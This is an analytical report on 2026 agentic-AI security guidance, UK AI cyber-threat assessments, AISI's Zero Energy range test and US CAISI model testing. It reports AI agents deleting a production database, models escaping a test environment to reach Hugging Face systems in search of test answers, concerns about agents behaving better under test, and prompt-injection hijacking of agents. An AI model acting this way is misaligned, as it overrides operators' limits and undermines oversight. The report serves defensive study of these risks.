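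Watching an agent takes less effort than approving its actions, but it only works if the damage happens slowly enough for someone to stop it. In spring 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of a start-up called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. No one watching could have been expected to react in time. Requiring approval might have prevented the deletion, and so would denying the agent permission to delete the database. Denying permission is the best answer to the objection about scale, because it needs nobody's attention once it is in place and reduces the number of actions people have to approve.

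For the cases that remain, the agencies would accept losing some of the speed. The NCSC's summary, as reprinted by New Business, says that if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what an agent does, the agent "is not ready for deployment". If nobody can review or reverse an agent's high-impact actions, the lack of reviewers is a good reason not to let the agent take them. Some companies will still find the agencies' position too strict, particularly if their competitors ignore it.

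### Ordinary security practice

Much of the guidance would be familiar to a security manager who had never used AI. It recommends least privilege, separate identities, logs, tested incident plans and supplier checks. These measures are all long established, so a reader could fairly ask why six agencies needed a new document for them.

The agencies agree that most of this is ordinary practice and see that as an advantage. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to manage AI within their existing security programmes, reasoning much as NIST did about its overlays. If an organisation set up a separate programme for AI, each team might assume the other was checking the agent's access to email. The NCSC also said that many of the risks "are not new" and pointed readers to the European standard EN 304 223 for basic requirements that cover agents too.

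Agents also make old weaknesses, such as excessive access, more dangerous. An employee may have access to thousands of contracts she has never opened, but this does little harm because she has no reason to look at them and would hesitate if a stranger's email told her to. An agent with the same access might follow the email's instructions and could open all the contracts in minutes, so correcting the excessive access has become much more urgent.

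Some of the advice is new. Few organisations have had to check whether a program was pursuing a different goal from the one they approved, or whether it behaved better during tests. The agencies also recommend keeping persuasive language out of tool descriptions, which would be an unusual recommendation for ordinary software. They acknowledge that rules written for people don't always work for agents, and that the available security tools and standards have gaps. On these newer problems, they tend to say what to achieve, such as detecting "goal drift", without explaining how an ordinary company could do it.

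Like NIST's overlays, the guidance is hardest to use for organisations that never adopted ordinary security measures. An appendix lists measures to have in place before introducing AI agents, including strong authentication, temporary credentials, supply chain checks and a tested incident plan. For a small firm with few of these, the guidance amounts to advice to wait, although the agencies don't put it that way.

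Events since May have supported the agencies' emphasis on limits outside the model. In July, ASD described an OpenAI test in which AI models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, in search of the solution to the test. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do this. It does show that a capable agent can get through a barrier that its operators expected to hold. ASD responded by recommending several overlapping layers of protection and repeating that AI-specific measures should "complement, not replace" established ones.

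### How organisations have responded

The clearest responses so far have come from advisers. Within three weeks, the law firm A&O Shearman summarised the guidance for clients in *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), including the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Forrester predicted that public and private organisations would adopt the guidance, but it has a commercial interest in that prediction because it offers its own framework, AEGIS, as a way to carry out the guidance. In Britain, the accountants' professional body covered the NCSC's August advice in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*.

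This shows that the advice has reached people who influence companies' decisions, but not that companies have reduced any agent's permissions. Better evidence would be the share of organisations that give each agent its own identity, or how often human reviewers reject agents' actions. The second measure would be harder to interpret, because a reviewer might approve 10,000 actions in a row either because the agent is very good or because the reviewer has stopped reading them.

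The agencies have kept adding to the guidance. The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is in some respects more practical than the May text. Turner describes a four-level scale for network access, from an agent that can connect to anything to one that runs on a local model with no outside connection. An organisation can place itself on that scale more easily than on a list of more than 100 unranked practices. The NCSC also said that organisations must always be able to stop an agent immediately, including by cutting its connection to the model.

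The NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance to replace its interim August advice. Publishing that advice alone let the agency respond to the summer's incidents without first getting five other agencies to agree on a text.

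## Britain's warnings about AI-enabled attacks in 2026

The NCSC wrote its August advice for organisations that run AI agents, but throughout 2026 it also warned organisations of every kind about attackers who use AI. It drew on intelligence assessments, reports from victims, and laboratory tests by AISI. By 1 December it was telling organisations to install some security updates within hours.

### What the NCSC means by "likely"

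The judgements in the table come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The agency's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, but they can see how confident the analysts are from the probability terms they use. British government analysts share a set of these terms, each standing for a range of probabilities, called the PHIA yardstick after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

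| Term | Probability | Judgement for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states, criminals and other groups will gain access to AI-enabled ways of breaking in |
| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence |
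| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag behind or don't change |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers will develop advanced attacks that run from start to finish without people |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | All defenders will have access to AI for cyber security |

A "realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds, though many readers would take it to mean very unlikely. Analysts who use "highly likely" correctly should still be wrong in one or two of every ten such forecasts. The NCSC has published too few forecasts about AI for anyone to check its record against these odds.

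Headlines often weaken or omit the NCSC's probability terms. In November 2026 the agency judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) used "likely" in its headline, a weaker claim in the NCSC's vocabulary. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gave no probability in its headline. Neither did the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, whose headline described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

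The deadline is also unclear. Two years from November 2026 is late 2028, but EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives it as "before 2028", almost a year earlier.

### From a forecast to 2027 to a forecast to 2028

The NCSC has been making such forecasts since at least January 2024. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published that month, said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. The May 2025 assessment kept that view and forecast that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

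The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, extends the period to 2028. The annual review, published on 3 November, has judgements for the same period, including the one on ransomware. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency also expects China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028. In the review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale.

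The NCSC's 2026 forecast is stronger than its 2025 one. In 2025 it gave slightly less than a 50% chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences lagged. In 2026 it gave at least an 80% chance that a particular kind of attack would happen. The two forecasts cover different events, so comparing them doesn't show how much the danger has grown. The 2026 forecast is easier to check because a ransomware attack on a water company or a hospital is hard to miss.

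The term "AI-powered malware" still needs a definition. If it includes any malicious program that a chatbot helped write, the forecast could come true without anyone noticing, because investigators often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. The forecast would be much harder to fulfil if the term covers only malware that consults an AI model while it runs.

### The incident record up to November

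For much of 2026, the NCSC's incident figures didn't show a large increase. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports an April speech by Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive. The NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same rate as in October 2025, but investigators now traced most of them to hostile governments instead of criminals. In June, Horne gave a lecture at RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes him saying that many significant incidents were possible only because "the fundamentals are not in place".

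Counts like these are a poor measure of attackers' use of AI. A victim can report that someone stole its customer records, but usually cannot tell whether the thief or a model wrote the phishing email.

On 22 June the Five Eyes agencies issued a joint statement, which Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls "rare". They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They named no particular model. Like the NCSC's analysts, they thought AI would mostly intensify existing kinds of attack. Their recommendations, none of them specific to AI, were that organisations cut unnecessary outside connections, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach.

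Three months later, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true when the NCSC launched its annual review, but Horne warned that Britain could see an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. His evidence was mostly about software flaws. Big suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the project behind Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

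Those numbers show that people are finding flaws much faster, which Horne credited to AI, but not that attackers are exploiting them. Attackers can't use a fixed flaw against anyone who has installed the update, so a surge in fixes could even improve security. But organisations that don't install the updates are at greater risk, because an attacker can study an update to learn what was wrong. The agency noted that even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix.

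### The "marked rise" since September

On 24 November the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it had not reported before. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post by three NCSC staff, who had seen more such attacks in several sectors since September. The attackers were using AI agents that others had built to test defences. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. Many relied on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

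This conflicts with the annual review less than it seems to, because the review covers the year to 31 August and the rise began just after that. Reports from victims also take time to arrive and analyse. But "marked rise" has no figure attached and refers only to attacks that use AI. If criminals who used to break in by hand have switched to agents, AI-assisted attacks could double while the total stayed the same. The number of nationally significant incidents over the winter would be better evidence for Horne's warning.

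The most useful finding for defenders was that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents also gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. But in minutes, the agents found weaknesses such as forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's staff said that established security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

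Accidents during security evaluations of AI models support this finding. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. Although these models were capable of more, Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

However, the NCSC can only describe the attacks it hears about. Its staff noted that current agents are "noisy", meaning they set off alarms and leave obvious traces, and that future ones may be quieter. An agent that exploited an unknown flaw without setting off alarms would be the least likely to appear in an incident report. The agency's finding is therefore good evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about the most skilful ones.

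### The Zero Energy test

AISI can study attacks that nobody has reported yet by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI had planted a way into that network for models to find. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results from the hardest of these ranges.

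Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has separate parts for general business, administration and research. It includes a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrator control of the research part.

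AISI tested three OpenAI models released between July and November 2026, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. The costs are for model usage.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of a fault in AISI's infrastructure. The five hours in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer. Some coverage compared those five months with the five hours, as if the model had outdone human attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its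 Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it.

How the models succeeded matters at least as much as their score. Without instructions on how to get in, they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve this range. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so AISI has only one test case for the broader claim that AI can break into well-defended networks. More runs against that network wouldn't show how the model would do against a different one.

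The network also lacked some of the defences a company might have. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage before someone stopped it. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. This may have mattered, since the models' goal was to obtain an administrator's login secret. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

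The task was even easier because AISI mistakenly let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, giving them much of the access of an attacker already inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after getting in than of how easily it gets in. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to separate the two problems in the next version by starting models either outside the network or from a foothold within it.

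Other limits of the test could have made the result too low or too high. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer careless employees to exploit. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have helped the models. That is fair for this test range but would be misleading for real networks, where active defenders could make the models do worse.

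Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, was more cautious about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all the tasks that simulated network attacks, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had some protections missing. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of tasks on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was much better at breaking in than at evading detection, which fits the NCSC's description of noisy attacks.

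### How the 2025 forecast has held up

By December 2026, most of the NCSC's May 2025 judgements looked sound. Attackers were mostly using AI to improve familiar methods, as its analysts had thought highly likely. Cheap open models and resold access had let a wider range of attackers use AI. The large number of software fixes suggests that the analysts were right to identify the discovery of flaws as the most important development. The increase in attacks that they called almost certain was slow to appear in the public evidence, but it came within the forecast period.

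The analysts' judgement on automation has held up less well. They thought it unlikely (a probability of 25–35%) that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. They also said, without giving a probability, that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". Two models have since carried out such an attack in a laboratory without human involvement. This alone doesn't prove the analysts wrong, because their forecast was about real attacks and unlikely events sometimes happen. But companies whose plans assume they will face only skilled human attackers until 2027 should revisit those plans.

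The analysts had also written that "technical surprise is likely", and this turned out to be right. But the warning is of limited use for planning a budget, because readers can't tell from it which of the other judgements to distrust.

Some of the judgements are almost impossible to score. The judgement about critical systems applied only if defences lagged or stayed the same, and nobody has defined how much improvement would stop it applying. The predicted "digital divide" between organisations that keep up with AI and those that don't would be hard to measure, and it existed in some form long before AI.

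### The advice of 1 December

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published it. In the NCSC blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

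The agency warned against reading the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British corporate networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security. "Possible" isn't on the PHIA yardstick, and the agency didn't specify the proportion. A blog post needn't be as formal as an assessment, but a board of directors would have trouble using this estimate to decide how much to spend.

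The NCSC also expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so people would no longer need special permission from OpenAI to switch them off. The estimate relies on AISI's finding that open models are four to six months behind the best ones. But AISI had warned in an earlier study that its measurements of the gap couldn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability, so the date is a reasonable but rough planning assumption.

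The advice itself has three parts:

- **Exposure to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be reachable from outside, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a private network. They should know what is still exposed, watch it continuously, and be able to isolate and restore it.
- **Old systems.** If nobody can scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside.
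- **Everything else.** Organisations should use passkeys or a second login step, keep tested backups, practise their response to incidents and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC asks organisations to update exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". This is the most demanding part of the advice and the main change from June, when the Five Eyes agencies asked organisations to speed up but did not set such a short deadline. The NCSC acknowledges that most of its other advice is old.

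Each kind of evidence supports a different part of this list. Incident reports are the best argument for dealing with exposed and outdated systems, because attackers are breaking into those now. The assessments suggest that the pressure will continue to at least 2028. Zero Energy warns that a reasonably well-kept network may not be enough, so it mainly supports monitoring, backups and the ability to isolate a system. It supports fast updating less directly, because the models did original research to find their way through the network, and an organisation can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody else has found.

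The evidence is also less independent than it looks. The NCSC helped design the test, AISI ran it, and the NCSC then cited the result to support advice it was already giving. I see no sign that this distorted the result, and AISI published a long list of limits. But tests by other laboratories on other networks would strengthen the evidence more than another government blog post would.

### Whether organisations can patch within hours

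The NCSC had already warned that the number of updates would grow. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that all organisations have "technical debt", a backlog of problems that builds up when they put short-term gains ahead of resilience. Skilled people with AI could now exploit that debt at scale, so organisations should prepare for a wave of fixes. The agency is therefore asking them to install a growing number of updates much faster.

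Installing updates takes less work than the number of flaws suggests, since one update can fix hundreds of them and takes about as long to install as an update that fixes one. Time is a bigger problem. If a local council's three IT staff work from nine to five on weekdays, they are there for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If suppliers released updates at random times, about three in four would arrive when the office was closed. An urgent fix published at five on a Friday would wait 64 hours until Monday morning. The council could meet the NCSC's target only by paying someone to be on call, letting its systems update automatically or moving them to a supplier that works around the clock.

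Automatic updates are the cheapest of these, but they can go wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Careful organisations test an update before installing it widely, which takes time. The council might reasonably accept an occasional hour offline for a public website in exchange for faster protection, but a water company would be reckless to do the same with the computers that control its pumps.

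Industrial and medical equipment is even harder to update quickly. It may have to run for months between planned shutdowns, and its manufacturer may need to approve each update. Mishcon de Reya notes that the Five Eyes agencies saw delays as a particular risk for operational systems with long update cycles. The agencies recommended isolating systems that don't need to be exposed, which is often the only realistic option. For example, if the manufacturer of a ten-year-old scanner has stopped issuing updates, the hospital can still block access to it from the internet.

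This is why the order of the advice matters. If the council has 40 systems exposed to the internet and disconnects 25, it has only 15 to update quickly. Suppliers might already maintain ten of those, leaving five for its own staff. A small team with an on-call rota can manage five, but probably not 40. An organisation that began with patching would spend most of its effort on systems it should have disconnected.

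I think most large organisations can meet the target on their exposed systems, and small ones can meet it mainly through their suppliers. It isn't achievable across a whole network, and the NCSC doesn't ask for that. An organisation that cuts its time from three weeks to three days still misses the target, but it shuts out attackers who need more than three days.

The delay is due more to money than to ignorance. Horne said that Britain had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" by running systems past the end of their lives and postponing upgrades. Whitehouse argued in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but lack commercial reasons to do it. The NCSC can't change that by publishing voluntary advice. The government has announced plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. If that became law, suppliers would bear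 part of the cost of poor security, and they are usually better placed than the council to prevent flaws.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Within two months, senior people at the NCSC have given different answers on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In September 2026 David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that it would help attackers more, at least in the short term. He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can try a new AI agent right away, while a hospital that wants to let an agent change its network has to persuade managers, check contracts and decide who is responsible if something goes wrong.

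Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. A criminal may be satisfied with an agent that breaks into only one company in a hundred, but a hospital will switch off a defensive agent that handles 99 alerts correctly and then wrongly disconnects the intensive care unit. Chismon thought that autonomous defences weren't yet mature enough to rely on, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while the defences caught up.

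In the annual review, by contrast, the agency wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, so they can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour, all of which an attacker has to work out from outside. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws first, with access to source code and system plans that an attacker has to steal. The agency added that this advantage "is not a given" and would need investment.

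Some evidence for this comes from the government's own systems. In Project DROMOS, officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government networks. They planned it as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. In a similar exercise, AISI found faults in the set-up of its own cloud systems and fixed enough of them to make the systems materially safer. But the methods that took more human work gave the clearest results. Defenders with few experts, who most need help, would therefore gain less from the same models.

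The two positions are compatible, because Chismon was writing about the near future and the annual review describes an advantage that defenders might gain with time and money. Finding a flaw may also be most of an attacker's job, but it is only the start of a defender's. I find Chismon's view more convincing for 2027, particularly for small organisations, since the models are improving faster than a council can replace its old systems. A company that already updates quickly and has its own security team could well end up safer than before.

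The government is funding several attempts to speed up cyber defence. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence for Cyber Shield, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents to work inside organisations. The first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks.

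Cyber Shield will be hard to reconcile with the guidance the NCSC signed in May, in which the Five Eyes agencies wanted people to approve an agent's high-impact actions. Blocking traffic on a hospital's network could be one of those. Requiring approval for each block would sacrifice the speed the government is paying for, but without approval a false alarm could cut off a working system. The NCSC could let the agents act alone only where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as blocking one unfamiliar address for ten minutes. That would stop some attacks and leave the more serious decisions to people, who would probably have less time to make them than they do now.

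## US model testing and the government's dealings with AI companies

AISI's closest American counterpart is CAISI, the small testing centre inside NIST. CAISI depends on developers for early access to most American models, and the same developers help US agencies write guidance. In summer 2026 the government became more forceful with these companies. It made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch, while describing its arrangements with AI developers as voluntary.

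### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which specialises in measurement. Testing a model is largely a measurement problem. NIST seems an unusual place for national security work because it gathers no intelligence and can't punish anyone, but companies may be more willing to give an unreleased model to an agency that can't fine them. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST also lists a test from this period that the institute and its British counterpart carried out together before the model was released.

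Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025 but kept it inside NIST and continued its testing. In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". CAISI must look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in AI from rival countries. It develops test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, which explains how a standards institute came to do security work. It must also resist what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

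CAISI's roles conflict. It is the AI industry's main contact in the government, but it also tests the industry's products and speaks up for them abroad. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI can test a model and publish its findings, but it can't set a standard that developers must meet.

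CAISI later renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to write an attack may still write one if an attacker finds a way round the refusal.

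In return, developers get free testing by specialists who work with the intelligence agencies. The public gets less from the arrangement, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

### A security test of a Chinese model

CAISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and compared it with American and Chinese rivals for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

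They measured its hacking ability with two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles from a university training platform.

| Model | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
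| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point for ExploitBench and three for CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2 is therefore behind all three American models, but GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the puzzles could be due to chance.

CAISI uses item response theory to combine its cyber tests, including older ones, into one score. Exam boards use the same method to estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would succeed about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That four-month gap is close to AISI's estimate of how far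 open models trail the best ones.

CAISI tested models for agent hijacking, its name for taking over an agent by indirect prompt injection, in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Staff hid hostile instructions in these and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, they picked the attacks that worked best in practice scenarios and then counted how often those succeeded in new scenarios. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. In a harder test, an automated system kept inventing attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This result is less certain because CAISI tried only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

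The Chinese results had been much worse a year earlier. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, a DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as American models to be hijacked, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. CAISI reported the improvement clearly, although its mandate includes tracking competition with China, which might have tempted it to play the improvement down. This is a point in favour of its independence.

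GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no stated malicious purpose. Refusing them all wouldn't be ideal either, because legitimate security researchers could give a model the same tasks. Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model anyway.

The evaluation also gives a good reason to use tests that developers haven't seen. Z.ai placed its model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. But it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training a model on them, even by accident, though it also means outsiders can't check them for mistakes or bias.

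CAISI also needed help from American companies for this report on a Chinese model. To measure the American models' maximum capabilities, it tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that only their developers could have provided, without some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cyber security on 21 May 2026 but rejected it a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. According to a commentary quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the only major change from the leaked draft was that the voluntary review before release had been cut from 90 days to 30.

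Much of the order concerns the government's own defences. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to speed up the protection of civilian federal systems. It also had to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The defence department had 30 days to prioritise protecting its own systems. Prosecutors also had to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

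The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real and help distribute the fixes. If three companies' models find the same flaw in a widely used program, the volunteers who maintain the program could get one confirmed report instead of three unchecked ones. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late, according to the CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

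Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, who get the model early. The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer than that.

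The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models count. The White House gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and required them only to consult NIST. It didn't mention CAISI, although CAISI already had agreements with the main developers. Even so, Johnson, a reporter for CyberScoop, writes that the White House came to treat CAISI's work as a key way to identify models with a major jump in ability.

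### How export controls removed two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5. Export controls usually stop companies from shipping sensitive goods abroad, but they can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, probably because an online service can't easily establish who is foreign. Access returned on 1 July.

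The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department itself has said that potential access alone is not a release. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

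The government's motives are hard to judge. Anthropic's Mythos models were unusually good at hacking, so officials could reasonably have worried about foreign spies using them. But the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over limits on the military use of its models, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. A full public explanation would have helped outsiders judge whether the motive was security or punishment.

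Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The company objected to making such a procedure "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Whether this is licensing

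Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, and makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He says no single measure amounts to licensing, but the government now influences the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so its agreement is weak evidence that it chose freely.

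Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump, but others share his view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning group that generally favours new technology, called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the GPT-5.6 case to show that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

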